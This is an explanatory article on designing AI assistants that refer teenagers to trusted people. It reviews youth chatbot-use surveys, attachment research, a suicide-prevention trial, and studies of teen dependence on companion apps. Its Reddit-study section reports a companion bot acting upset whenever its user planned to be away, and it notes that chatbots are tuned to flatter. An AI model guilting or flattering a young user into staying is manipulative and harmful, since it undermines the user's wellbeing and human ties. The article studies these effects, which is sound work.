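# Designing AI assistants that point young users toward trusted people

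## What it means for an assistant to point young users toward people

An AI chatbot points a young user toward people when its replies help with a problem and also make the user more likely to take it to someone in their own life, such as a parent, friend, teacher or doctor. This matters to designers and lawmakers because adolescents now bring chatbots their quarrels, worries and low moods as well as their homework, often without telling anyone. Hopelab, an organisation that works on young people's mental health, took part in workshops where clinicians, researchers, young people and technology companies discussed policy for these systems. One proposal was to require AI systems to prompt teenagers to connect with trusted adults.

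The ordinary case is far less serious than a crisis. For example, a 14-year-old is awake at one in the morning, and her friends have started a new group chat without her. She tells the whole story to ChatGPT, which is still open on her phone from the evening's homework.

The assistant could sympathise, ask what the others wrote and how that felt, and tell her she can come back any time. She may well feel better, but this keeps her in the chat, and she will still be typing at half past two. Or it could offer a sentence of concern and the number of a crisis line. Somebody in danger needs that number, but she is miserable about her friends, and she may conclude that she has said something wrong. A better approach is to take the quarrel seriously and help her work out what she wants to say about it. The assistant could then ask whether there is one girl in the group she still trusts, or an older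 sister, she could talk to in the morning, and how she might begin.

Calling that reply better assumes that the girl will act on the suggestion. Even if the chatbot suggests talking to the sister in perfectly chosen words, the girl may close the app and speak to nobody.

### Terms

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that companies build for many tasks, and some young people also use them for personal conversations. Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika present their chatbots as friends, partners or characters. This distinction between products does not determine how people use them, since a teenager can treat ChatGPT as a best friend or Replika as a toy.

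Reliance means regularly turning to the assistant for a kind of help. It may be harmless or useful, as when a student checks her chemistry answers with a chatbot every evening. Emotional dependence is reliance that is both hard for the user to stop and harmful to their sleep, school, wellbeing or relationships. A habit that a teenager would miss but that does no harm is not emotional dependence. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a figure who does not know or care about the person. Researchers first described such bonds in broadcast audiences. Unlike a television presenter, a chatbot answers the user, which may make the bond easier to form without making it mutual.

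A trusted person is someone the young user knows or can reach who is safe and able to help, which rules out some parents and some friends. A referral is a reply in which the assistant suggests that the user speak to a particular person or service, so "maybe talk to someone about this" barely counts. The suggestion about the sister is a referral. A handoff connects the user with a human, for instance through a button that opens a text line with a counsellor. Hopelab wants more than a referral in emergencies, and its crisis standards include handoffs to licensed counsellors.

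### Where a chatbot's replies come from

No single setting determines which reply the girl gets. A company first trains a model to predict text from a large body of writing, then trains it further on example replies and on ratings of its own replies. This later training strongly shapes how warm the model sounds, whether it ends on a question, and whether it mentions other people. If the raters favour whatever feels kindest in the moment, training will push the model toward the reply that keeps her typing.

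Companies also write documents describing how they want a model to behave, and use them in training and testing. OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, includes the U18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. After training, whoever runs a particular product can shape the model's behaviour there with a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. The same model can act as a maths tutor under one system prompt and a devoted boyfriend under another.

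Classifiers are separate models that sort messages into categories, such as possible self-harm, or estimate whether the user is a child. Their output can block a reply, pass the conversation to a different model or bring up a helpline banner. A message about a falling-out among friends will not normally trigger any of these responses, so a designer who works only on classifiers will improve the replies to rare emergencies but not the replies in ordinary conversations.

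The outer layer is the product's features, which include memory of past chats, notifications, reminders to take a break, and links to a parent's account. Handoffs also belong in this layer because the assistant's words alone can't place a call. Designers can make changes at each layer, but the layers can work against one another. For example, training may teach a model to suggest that a girl talk to her sister, while the app still sends the girl a notification at seven the next morning inviting her back to talk.

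### How many young people do this

The most detailed American figures on personal use come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the research institute RAND and published in *JAMA Pediatrics*. In November 2025, researchers asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever turned to a chatbot for mental health advice, defined as advice for when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The survey found that 19.2% had, equivalent to about eight million people nationally. Of those users, 91.7% found the advice helpful and 63.3% had told no one that they used a chatbot in this way, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult.

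These numbers should be read with caution. Most of the "helpful" answers were "somewhat helpful" (66.7%), while 25.0% chose "very helpful", and McBain and colleagues warn that the ratings may reflect a chatbot's tendency to flatter rather than the quality of its advice. The sample also included adults aged 18 to 21, who made up two-fifths of it after weighting and had the highest rate of use, 24.1%. Among those aged 12 to 14, 23 of 229 had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice, or one in ten before weighting. Only 184 respondents could say whether the advice helped and whom they had told, and 78 of them were adults.

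Use appears to be rising, though the trend is less certain than it looks. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), which reported an earlier survey by the same research group, put the figure at 13.1%. The newer paper dates that survey to 2024, but the earlier one gives February and March 2025 for the fieldwork, so the surveys were about nine months apart. Their wording also differed slightly. The share of users who sought such advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the first survey to 42.8% in the second, so monthly users were about 8.6% of all respondents in early 2025 and 8.2% in November. The growth, if it is real, came almost entirely from people who seek this advice less than monthly.

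The Pew Research Center has a cleaner sample of the ages that matter most here. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with a parent, in September and October 2025. Among teenagers who used chatbots, 18% had used one to "get emotional support or advice", which comes to 12% of all teenagers. The share was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among White teenagers. Parents were far less comfortable with this than with any other use in the survey. Only 18% would be okay with their teenager doing it, and 58% would not. Teenagers who don't tell their parents about it may expect them to disapprove.

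Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates media and technology for families, asked a broader question and found a higher figure. Its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI of any kind, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly 32% of all the children surveyed. The share among AI users rose with age, from 29% of those aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. Discussing a feeling is a lower bar than seeking support, and many of these children did it rarely. Only 13% of AI users did so at least once a week.

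The most encouraging finding for this approach comes from the same survey. Given the choice, 56% of children would take feelings or personal problems to a trusted adult first, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. The chatbot's share rose to 14% among children who often felt lonely, but most of them still preferred a person. However, the question began "if given the choice", and the girl with the group chat has few people she can turn to at one in the morning.

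Common Sense Media also found that, of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had given them information about where to get mental health support. Many of the other children's conversations will have been about things a clinic couldn't help with, so the remaining 61% shouldn't be counted as failures. The survey question also left out the kind of referral the 14-year-old needs, a nudge toward a friend or a sister.

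Some users are younger than the products allow. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a second Common Sense Media survey, run in 2026 with 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. More than a third of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. A designer who writes only for users aged 13 and over will miss part of the audience.

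### Why figures for "companions" run so much higher

The most widely circulated figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an "AI companion". It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), which surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media in April and May 2025. The figure seems hard to reconcile with Pew's 12%.

Most of the gap comes from the definition. Robb and Mann described AI companions to respondents as "digital friends or characters" that are there to text or talk to at any hour. They named Character.AI and Replika but said that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too, and their examples included chatting about your day or your interests. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT what it thought of a film could reasonably tick yes. Asked what companions were for, 12% of all teenagers in the same survey chose emotional or mental health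 support, the same as Pew's figure, and 9% chose "as a friend or best friend", while 46% saw them as a tool or program.

A more recent figure relies on a similarly broad definition. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covered a survey of some 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation (JED), a suicide-prevention charity. Nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That group includes the 15-year-old in the same story who kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive a chemistry test. The students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, according to its *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so they do not represent the country as a whole.

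The narrower figures better show designers how many teenagers seek comfort or advice from a chatbot. About one in eight had done so by late 2025, and a larger group mentions feelings in passing.

### What "told no one" leaves open

McBain and colleagues asked whether users had told anyone about using the chatbot, so some of the 63.3% who had not may still have talked to someone about what was troubling them. The girl may tell her mother the whole story of the group chat at breakfast and never mention that she went over it with ChatGPT first, much as she would not mention a web search.

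One result in the survey suggests that this happens. Of the 184 chatbot users, 54 had talked to a clinician about their mental health in the previous six months. Those 54 were about as likely as the other users to have told someone about the chatbot. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, but with so few people the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.43 to 2.35. So a fair number had probably told a clinician about the trouble and nobody about the chatbot. Young people who had seen a clinician were also more likely than others to have asked a chatbot for advice, perhaps because those in most distress try every kind of help. The survey did not cover whether the remaining users had confided in a friend or a parent.

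Robb and Mann came closer to measuring whether teenagers use AI in place of people. They found that a third of companion users had at some point chosen to talk to an AI instead of a real person about something important or serious, though half of that group had done so only once or twice. The full group is about a quarter of all teenagers, although Common Sense Media's announcement of *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* gives the figure as a third of teens.

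None of these surveys followed the same young people over time, so they cannot show whether chatbots draw teenagers away from friends or whether lonely teenagers seek out chatbots. The same doubt applies to Gallup's finding that young people who use AI as a friend report more loneliness.

Evidence also suggests that some users have nobody to go to. Surgo Health, a health data company, surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. According to The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026), 12% of those who reported mental health struggles had used generative AI for support. The foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* reports that 65% of these users said they did so partly because they had no one they trusted to confide in. That figure is probably based on about 150 people at most, some of them in their twenties. Young people were also two to three times as likely to have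 turned to AI if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they did not know that professional help was possible. A teenager with no one to confide in cannot follow the advice to "talk to someone you trust" until she has worked out who that might be.

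## Working out what adolescents need from other people

Attachment theory gives the most developed account of what people look for in the few others who matter most to them. The psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed it to explain why small children cling to particular adults, and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth tested it by observing how infants reacted when their mothers left the room and came back. Bowlby described attachment as a strong disposition to seek closeness to "a specific figure", above all when frightened, tired or ill. For example, a frightened toddler will settle for a kind stranger only until her mother arrives.

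Four kinds of behaviour mark such a bond. The child stays close to the figure (proximity seeking) and goes to the figure for comfort when something upsets her (safe haven). Once she has calmed down, she explores, confident that the figure will be there if she needs help (secure base). She also protests when the figure disappears without explanation (separation distress).

A child who falls off a climbing frame can run to her father, cry while he holds her, and be climbing again within two minutes. Her return to play shows that the comfort worked. For a 14-year-old, the process is slower and harder to see. She tells her mother she is upset about a new group chat, feels better, and goes to school ready to ask her friends about it. An attachment figure both comforts her and helps her return to her friends, so a designer should ask whether a reply soothes the user and what it makes her readier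 to do.

### How these functions move toward friends and partners

Teenagers turn to friends for some things while still relying on their parents for others. Most later work starts from a 1994 study in which the psychologists Cindy Hazan and Debra Zeifman asked children and adolescents whom they turned to for closeness, comfort and a secure base. *WHOTO*, a questionnaire associated with their work, asks people whom they want to be with when they feel down, whom they most like to spend time with, and whom they would tell first about an achievement. *Attachment and Images of Parents and of the Romantic Partner* summarises the 1994 results: 53% of children aged 6 and 7 already preferred peers for closeness, and about 63% of those aged 11 to 14 preferred them for comfort, but only 40% of those aged 15 to 17 preferred them as a secure base. The percentages describe different age groups, so they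 don't track individual children over time, but they suggest that young people turn to peers first for closeness, then for comfort, and last for a secure base.

Later researchers doubted that questions about feeling down measure attachment. In 2010, Rosenthal and Kobak based the Important People Interview on the difference between an emergency and an ordinary bad day. Three of its nine questions measure the attachment bond: whom the teenager feels closest to, whom she would miss most during two weeks alone across the country, and whom she would call first if she woke up in hospital after a car hit her. The other six cover everyday support and company. Teenagers often name different people for the two sets, since the friend they talk to after a bad day may not be the person they would call from the hospital.

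For *Transfer of Early to Late Adolescents’ Attachment Figures*, Umemura, Lacinová and colleagues (2020) asked 215 Czech adolescents aged 11 to 18 the three emergency questions six times over two years. Those who had moved from parents to peers as their main attachment figures rarely moved back. The move toward friends was more common in early than late adolescence. Some adolescents treated parents or romantic partners as their exclusive attachment figures, but they did not treat friends this way.

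*Longitudinal Associations Between Adolescents’ Attachment Preferences for Parents and Peers* (Umemura, Xu and Lacinová, 2026) reports the overall ranking for the same 215 adolescents. Mothers came first, followed by fathers, other relatives and then friends. Older pupils ranked friends higher and parents lower than younger pupils did. The pupils attended academically selective schools and tended to come from comfortable families, and four in five lived with both biological parents, so designers should not assume the same order in every home.

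These results conflict with Hazan and Zeifman's less than they first appear to, because the questions differ. A teenager can take most of her troubles to her friends and still need her mother to be the one who comes if something terrible happens. Her quarrel over the group chat is an ordinary trouble, which she would probably take to a friend if her friends had not caused it.

Parents may remain a secure base because other people take so long to become one. Umemura and colleagues describe a study by Fagundes and Schindler in which young adults came to prefer a romantic partner for closeness and comfort after about four months, but as a secure base only after two years. A parent has had more than a decade to become a secure base, and usually also has a car, some money and the legal authority to speak to a school or a doctor. *Attachment networks in young adults* found that both parents were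 still very important as a secure base even after friends and partners had become central in other ways.

### Whether it matters whom they turn to

Whether young adolescents turn more to parents or to friends for support may matter. In *Turning to friends in preference to parents for support in early adolescence*, Wright, Sharp and colleagues (2023) asked 671 British 13-year-olds how much they turned to a parent and to a friend when upset or worried, and also measured their depressive symptoms. Girls who favoured friends over parents tended to have more symptoms. The correlation was 0.41 for girls and 0.05 for boys, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

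The separate scores are more informative than the difference between them. Girls who turned more to a parent had markedly fewer symptoms (−0.51). How much they turned to friends had almost no relation to their symptoms (0.02), so going to a friend did no visible harm. Wright and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they could not tell which came first. A girl may grow depressed because she has no parent to turn to, or she may stop talking to her parents because she is depressed.

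The Czech study did follow its participants over time. Two years later, adolescents who had ranked their mothers higher had fewer behaviour problems, according to their parents, and those who had ranked friends higher had fewer emotional and peer problems, according to their teachers. Only these two of the 24 associations remained significant after correction for the number tested, and both were small. Umemura and colleagues also point out that a young person whom a parent has abused may need encouragement to rely on somebody else. None of this supports sending every teenager to her parents or treating friends as second best. An assistant has more reason to worry about a user who has entirely stopped turning to one group, such as parents or friends.

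### Testing a chatbot against each function

A chatbot does best on proximity. It is on the girl's phone at one in the morning and always replies within seconds, which no parent can do, since parents sleep and have other children to look after. In Bowlby's account, though, closeness matters because it lets the attachment figure protect the child, as a father near the climbing frame can catch his daughter if she falls. If the girl is in danger, the chatbot can give good advice and perhaps put her in touch with a counsellor, but it cannot come and get her.

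Comfort is the need a chatbot comes closest to meeting. It can respond seriously to the story of the group chat and help her calm down, and most users in the RAND survey found such advice helpful. But she has to start the conversation, whereas her mother might see her pick at her dinner, or notice that she has stopped mentioning a friend she used to mention every day, and ask about it. Software can search her messages for signs of distress, and a product with memory can follow up the next day on something she typed, but neither will detect a trouble she has never written about, and the teenagers who most need someone to notice may write nothing.

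A chatbot is much weaker as a secure base. It can encourage a nervous 15-year-old to audition for the school play and run lines with him all evening. But according to attachment theory, he can take the risk because he expects somebody to be there if it goes badly, and that person may have to drive him home, speak to the drama teacher or sit with him while he says nothing. A parent also has to live with the results of bad advice. If a father tells his son to confront a bully and the boy comes home hurt, the father must deal with the school, the injury and his own guilt. The company behind a chatbot may face legal consequences for its product, but nobody in the conversation has that day-to-day responsibility.

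The asymmetry is clearest during separation. A teenager may feel distress when a chatbot goes offline or an update changes its personality. If she disappears for a week, her parents will look for her but the chatbot won't, although the app may send a notification.

Practice at falling out and making up becomes important in adolescence, but attachment theory's list of needs leaves it out. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) draws on developmental research and expert consultations to explain why this practice matters. A teenager expects her friend to laugh at a joke, but the friend goes quiet. The mismatch pushes her to revise her view of the friend or the joke, and to try something different next time. Embarrassment, disagreement and rejection are unpleasant, but they teach her things she can't learn from people who always agree with her.

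Chatbots tend to remove this friction, because companies often tune them to be agreeable and reassuring. A designer could make a chatbot argue more, and a teenager can ask it to play an angry friend, but only the teenager can be hurt. If the girl insults her sister, she will have to apologise and find out whether her sister accepts, whereas she can insult the chatbot and get the same warm greeting the next day.

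Neugnot-Cerioli also thinks chatbots can help teenagers rehearse a hard conversation or put a worry into words. That seems right, provided the teenagers then have the conversation. The argument that frictionless talk weakens social skill is based on what researchers know about how adolescents learn from one another. It predicts harm from heavy use of chatbots in place of friends but does not measure any.

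### Whether to call the bond attachment or parasocial

A teenager who seeks out a chatbot when upset, feels comforted by it and grieves when it changes behaves much like someone with an attachment. Attachment theory doesn't require the chatbot to have feelings for her. Bowlby defined attachment by the child's disposition, and children become attached even to neglectful parents. The psychologist Harry Harlow found that infant monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy that offered only something soft to hold.

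Better objections come from the rest of the definition. Ainsworth reserved the term attachment bond for a lasting tie to someone who is both a safe haven and a secure base, and most teenage romances do not meet that standard either. A chatbot that provides comfort but little security meets part of it. Harlow's monkey experiments also support the other side of the argument, because the monkeys were drawn to the dummy by touch, which a chatbot cannot offer. Researchers could settle some of this by letting teenagers name a chatbot in the Important People Interview. Teenagers might often name it for the everyday questions about a bad day, but probably few would pick it as the first to tell if they woke up in a hospital.

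The other candidate term, "parasocial", comes from Donald Horton and Richard Wohl's 1956 work on radio and television performers who spoke to their audiences as if in private conversation. The audience could not change what a performer said next by responding.

Researchers disagree about whether to call a user's relationship with a chatbot "parasocial". Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) describe four positions in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. Some researchers keep the word because the system has no experience of its own, while others find it too narrow for a partner that responds, remembers earlier talks and can change the course of a conversation. A third group prefers terms such as "artificial intimacy", and a fourth avoids the question and studies the effects.

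Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that a relationship with a chatbot feels two-way because the chatbot answers what the user has just said, carries a history from one conversation to the next, and seems to be a particular someone. A television presenter has only the last of these features. The researchers studied 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief toward a companion even though they knew it was artificial. The posts cannot show how common these feelings are, because people choose whether to post about such things and nobody checked their ages.

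"Parasocial" still fits a teenager's relationship with a chatbot in the sense that only the teenager has anything at stake. But the word can wrongly suggest that a chatbot is as distant as a television presenter, or that reminding the teenager what it is will end the bond. "Attachment" conveys how strongly a teenager may feel but can imply a protector who isn't there. For a designer, the choice of word matters less than which of a teenager's needs the assistant meets, because she may get real comfort from it and still have no one who would notice her absence.

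### What happened when adults got a call every week

If human ties supply what a chatbot cannot, a programme that strengthens them ought to help. The closest test comes from the Youth-Nominated Support Team, a programme in which researchers asked suicidal adolescents in American psychiatric hospitals to name people who could support them after they went home.

The first trial, *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)*, randomly assigned 289 adolescents in psychiatric hospitals to usual treatment, either alone or with the programme. After six months, the programme had made no overall difference to suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, emotional symptoms or daily functioning. Girls who received it reported a larger fall in suicidal thoughts than girls who had usual treatment alone, but that comparison is weaker than the randomised one because it excludes girls who were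 assigned to the programme and never took part.

In the second version, supporters now had to be adults, and the researchers updated the teaching materials, according to *A Further Look at Therapeutic Interventions for Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm*. Between 2002 and 2005, the trial enrolled 448 patients aged 13 to 17 from two hospitals. All had attempted suicide or seriously considered it within the previous four weeks, and about three-quarters had attempted it at some point in their lives.

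Adolescents in the programme group named an average of 3.4 "caring adults" each from family, school or the wider community. The adults attended a session about the young person's problems and treatment plan, the warning signs of suicide, and how to talk with adolescents. They learned how to support treatment and encourage better choices. For the next three months they kept in regular contact with the adolescent, and programme staff phoned the adults every week to help.

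The short-term results were again modest. According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019), the programme group had fewer suicidal thoughts after six weeks, but the difference had disappeared by 12 months. The trial found no clear effect on depression, substance use or suicide attempts over that year.

*Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents* (King, Arango and colleagues, 2019) matched all 448 participants to national death records 11 to 14 years after they entered hospital. Thirteen of the 225 who received only usual treatment had died, compared with two of the 223 in the programme. The risk of death was 6.62 times as high with usual treatment alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.49 to 29.35, so the true ratio could be much smaller or much larger.

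Fifteen deaths are too few to be strong evidence. If three of the thirteen deaths had occurred in the other group, the split would have been ten to five, which chance could easily produce. King and colleagues also ran the mortality analysis after the fact, as one of many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center, in its summary *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality*, judges that the small number of deaths makes it very difficult to draw conclusions.

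Eight of the thirteen deaths after usual treatment were drug overdoses and three were suicides, while the programme group had one suicide and one homicide. The difference in confirmed suicides was not statistically significant. Most of the gap therefore comes from overdoses, which adds to the puzzle because the programme had shown no effect on substance use in its first year. In the programme's favour, its group began the trial with somewhat heavier use of alcohol and drugs, which should have made later deaths more likely.

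Arnold Ventures rates the evidence as suggestive and asks for a second trial, which seems right. The programme may have saved lives, perhaps because some of the adults stayed involved long after the calls stopped, but nobody recorded whether they did. The patients were also in far greater danger than a typical teenager who tells a chatbot about a quarrel.

### Evidence from schools

Schools work with a much wider range of young people, and the evidence on suicide is stronger for school programmes. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, an overview of systematic reviews, drew on 13 studies of school-based prevention programmes among people aged 10 to 23. Over 3 to 12 months, the programmes probably cut the risk of suicidal thoughts by about a third (risk ratio 0.67) and the risk of suicide attempts by nearly half (risk ratio 0.53). The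 evidence for both results was rated as moderate certainty.

Of the overview's roughly 337,000 participants, 320,500 were residents of a single county in one study, and the other twelve studies had fewer than 17,000 between them. More important for designers, it is unclear whether the programmes led students to seek help, because the certainty of that evidence was very low. A school programme might prevent suicide attempts by sending students to adults, by teaching them to cope, or by changing how they talk about suicide. The result therefore gives good reason to run such programmes, but much weaker support for any particular sentence in a chatbot's reply.

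### What a referral leaves out

The hospital programme did more than tell patients to talk to an adult. Staff let each adolescent choose the adults, so the supporters were people the patient already saw as caring. Staff then explained to those adults what was wrong and how to help. The adults kept in touch over the following weeks, so patients did not have to find the courage to start every conversation.

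The advice "Talk to an adult you trust" doesn't help a young person choose the adult or prepare for the conversation. Even if a 14-year-old girl works out whom to trust, he may be hearing about the problem for the first time and have no idea what she wants from him. If he tries to solve it at once or calls another girl's mother, the 14-year-old may decide never to tell him anything again.

An assistant can help by asking a young user who has helped her before and letting her choose whom to contact. It is encouraging that adolescents in severe distress could name an average of 3.4 adults when asked, though families who agreed to join a trial may have had more support than most. The assistant can also help her prepare the adult, for instance with a text message that tells her aunt what happened and asks her to listen before giving advice.

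An AI assistant can't phone a chosen adult, such as an aunt, every week for three months. Neither trial tested the parts of the programme separately, so the choice of adults, the coaching or the calls may have mattered most. A designer who uses only the parts that fit in a chat window therefore can't assume they will produce the same results.

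## Estimating how far chatbots make young users dependent

Teenagers have described their dependence on chatbots at length, mostly on Reddit, but these accounts cannot show how common the problem is. The best-known experiments on its causes made careful measurements of adults, most of whom are too old to represent young users.

### What teenagers describe on Reddit

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from Reddit's Character.AI forum, dated January 2023 to April 2025. The writers stated or strongly implied that they were 13 to 17.

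Most posts did not explain how the habit began, but those that did mentioned comfort more often than fun. The researchers counted 39 posts about coping with stress or escaping problems, 24 about loneliness and 13 about mental health support, against 10 about creative writing and 8 about boredom. One teenager had built a bot to act as a father figure. Others came to write stories with favourite characters and found it hard to leave because the stories never ended.

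The researchers looked for signs of dependence using a model of behavioural addiction that psychologists also apply to gaming and social media. The model has six components. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), lifts their mood (mood modification) and takes more and more time to satisfy them (tolerance). Stopping the activity causes distress (withdrawal), and people who stop go back to it (relapse). The activity clashes with the rest of their life, or with their own wish to cut down (conflict).

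Conflict was the most common sign of dependence. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated that they could not stop overusing the site, and in 40 they put it ahead of everything else. Some had skipped meals or classes, and one reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Attachment to a bot came up in 43 posts and damaged friendships in 24. One teenager had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to the app.

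There was less evidence for some other components. Fifteen posts described quitting and going back, and only five described needing more and more time with the bots. The most common sign of withdrawal, found in 22 posts, was being upset by changes to the site, but plenty of people get upset about changes to software they could easily give up.

In 40 posts, teenagers recognized that the habit was hurting them, and in 36 they asked other users how to quit. In another 17, they blamed new content filters for making the bots dull. In 18 posts, use fell after the teenager made friends, began a relationship or found other priorities. These may be the most useful posts for a designer. Several of their writers had not set out to quit but lost interest once they had company.

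These counts don't measure how common such problems are among young users. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "obsess", "unhealthy" and "addict", so almost every post they coded was about a problem. Teenagers who use a chatbot casually have no reason to write about it, and neither do those who are badly dependent but haven't noticed. The forum had more than 2.5 million members, and the 318 posts came from 291 accounts. The posts are good evidence that some teenagers find a companion app hard to stop using and are harmed by it.

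The September 2026 study of 3,930 posts from likely teenagers, also by Namvarpour and colleagues, covers more products, including Replika and ChatGPT. About 44% of the posts described harms such as guilt, neglected schoolwork or loss of control, and about 40% described AI as always available for support. These shares are also inflated because the search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems.

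The larger study is more useful for its accounts of how users practiced with chatbots. One user rehearsed romantic conversations with a Character.AI bot and gained the confidence to tell a crush that they liked him. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat because it felt less awkward than doing so with a person. A third found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it directly to someone.

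Practicing with a chatbot did not always lead users to other people. One user felt guilty about pursuing somebody at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, and another had a bot that acted upset whenever the user planned to be away. In the crush story, rehearsing with a chatbot did lead to a real conversation, but single accounts are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend

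A survey is less prone to selection bias than a set of Reddit posts because it also reaches people who have no problem to report. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a survey by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. It covered people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, so many of them were adults. Gault puts the sample at more than 16,000, while Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 15,925.

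A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Yet about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. If both percentages describe the whole sample, at least roughly four in five companion users had such a friendship, because even if everyone without one was a companion user, they would make up only about a fifth of that group. Having one friend doesn't prevent loneliness, however.

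The link with loneliness may not be specific to AI. Век reports that 42% of respondents with a very strong attachment to digital life felt markedly lonely, compared with 20% of those with a weak attachment. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness or AI use came first, or whether something else explains both.

They also looked at young people with no close friends, online or in person. The characteristic that stood out in this group was having no trusted adult outside the family. The association remained substantial after the researchers accounted for country, age, gender and the quality of the relationship with parents. A referral that assumes the user has a helpful teacher or coach may therefore fail users who have no close friends to turn to.

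### Following the same users for a year

Surveying the same people twice can show what changed. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. They studied the app's users in general, not adolescents.

People who used the chatbots heavily at the start were more likely to be using them a year later, and by then they also told the chatbots more about themselves. Early use had no direct link to later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for people's initial wellbeing and their chatbot use at the end. But each standard deviation of heavier use at the second survey went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person, and less time with people went with lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two links gives a difference in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations, which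 is too small to notice in one person.

Zhang and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with chatbots displacing people. But their analysis measures in-person contact and current chatbot use in the same survey, so it cannot show which changed first. Users who lost a friend and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same pattern. Almost two-thirds of the original group did not return for the second survey. Of those who did, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using Character.AI within roughly a year.

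Moen (2026) describes a study of more than 2,000 adults, also over 12 months, in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app company's website. The study found that people who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and that lonelier people turned to chatbots more. This is consistent with a vicious circle, but an illness or a move to a new town could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

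### Relief that lasts an evening

Experiments can distinguish cause from coincidence, and the shortest ones have found benefits from chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

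Comparing a chatbot with a stranger is a weak test for a teenager who could talk to her sister instead. The review also describes an experiment in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. The people in the human group had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped. A peer can also introduce someone to other people, which a chatbot can't do.

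These results help explain why so many users in the RAND survey found a chatbot's advice helpful. The calm a girl feels after talking to a chatbot at two in the morning is real, but researchers need longer trials to learn whether repeated relief leaves her better off.

### What happened over four weeks

In 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These assignments made little consistent difference to loneliness, time with other people or emotional dependence. People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they may have been struggling already, since the researchers did not assign how long people used it. Every group used the chatbot,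 so the researchers could not compare using it with going without.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial that tested the chatbot's manner more directly. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and showed a personal interest in the user.

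People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. On scales from 0 to 100, they felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended and 10.3 points better understood than people who talked to the colder versions, and their wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher. Attachment peaked at a level of warmth about halfway between the unaltered model and the warmest version. The median model released in 2025 was already a little more than halfway to that peak.

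The attachment brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health after a month. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness with social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Warmer models put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but that advantage shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the short experiments, since a chatbot can improve someone's mood after a conversation without changing how lonely they are in general.

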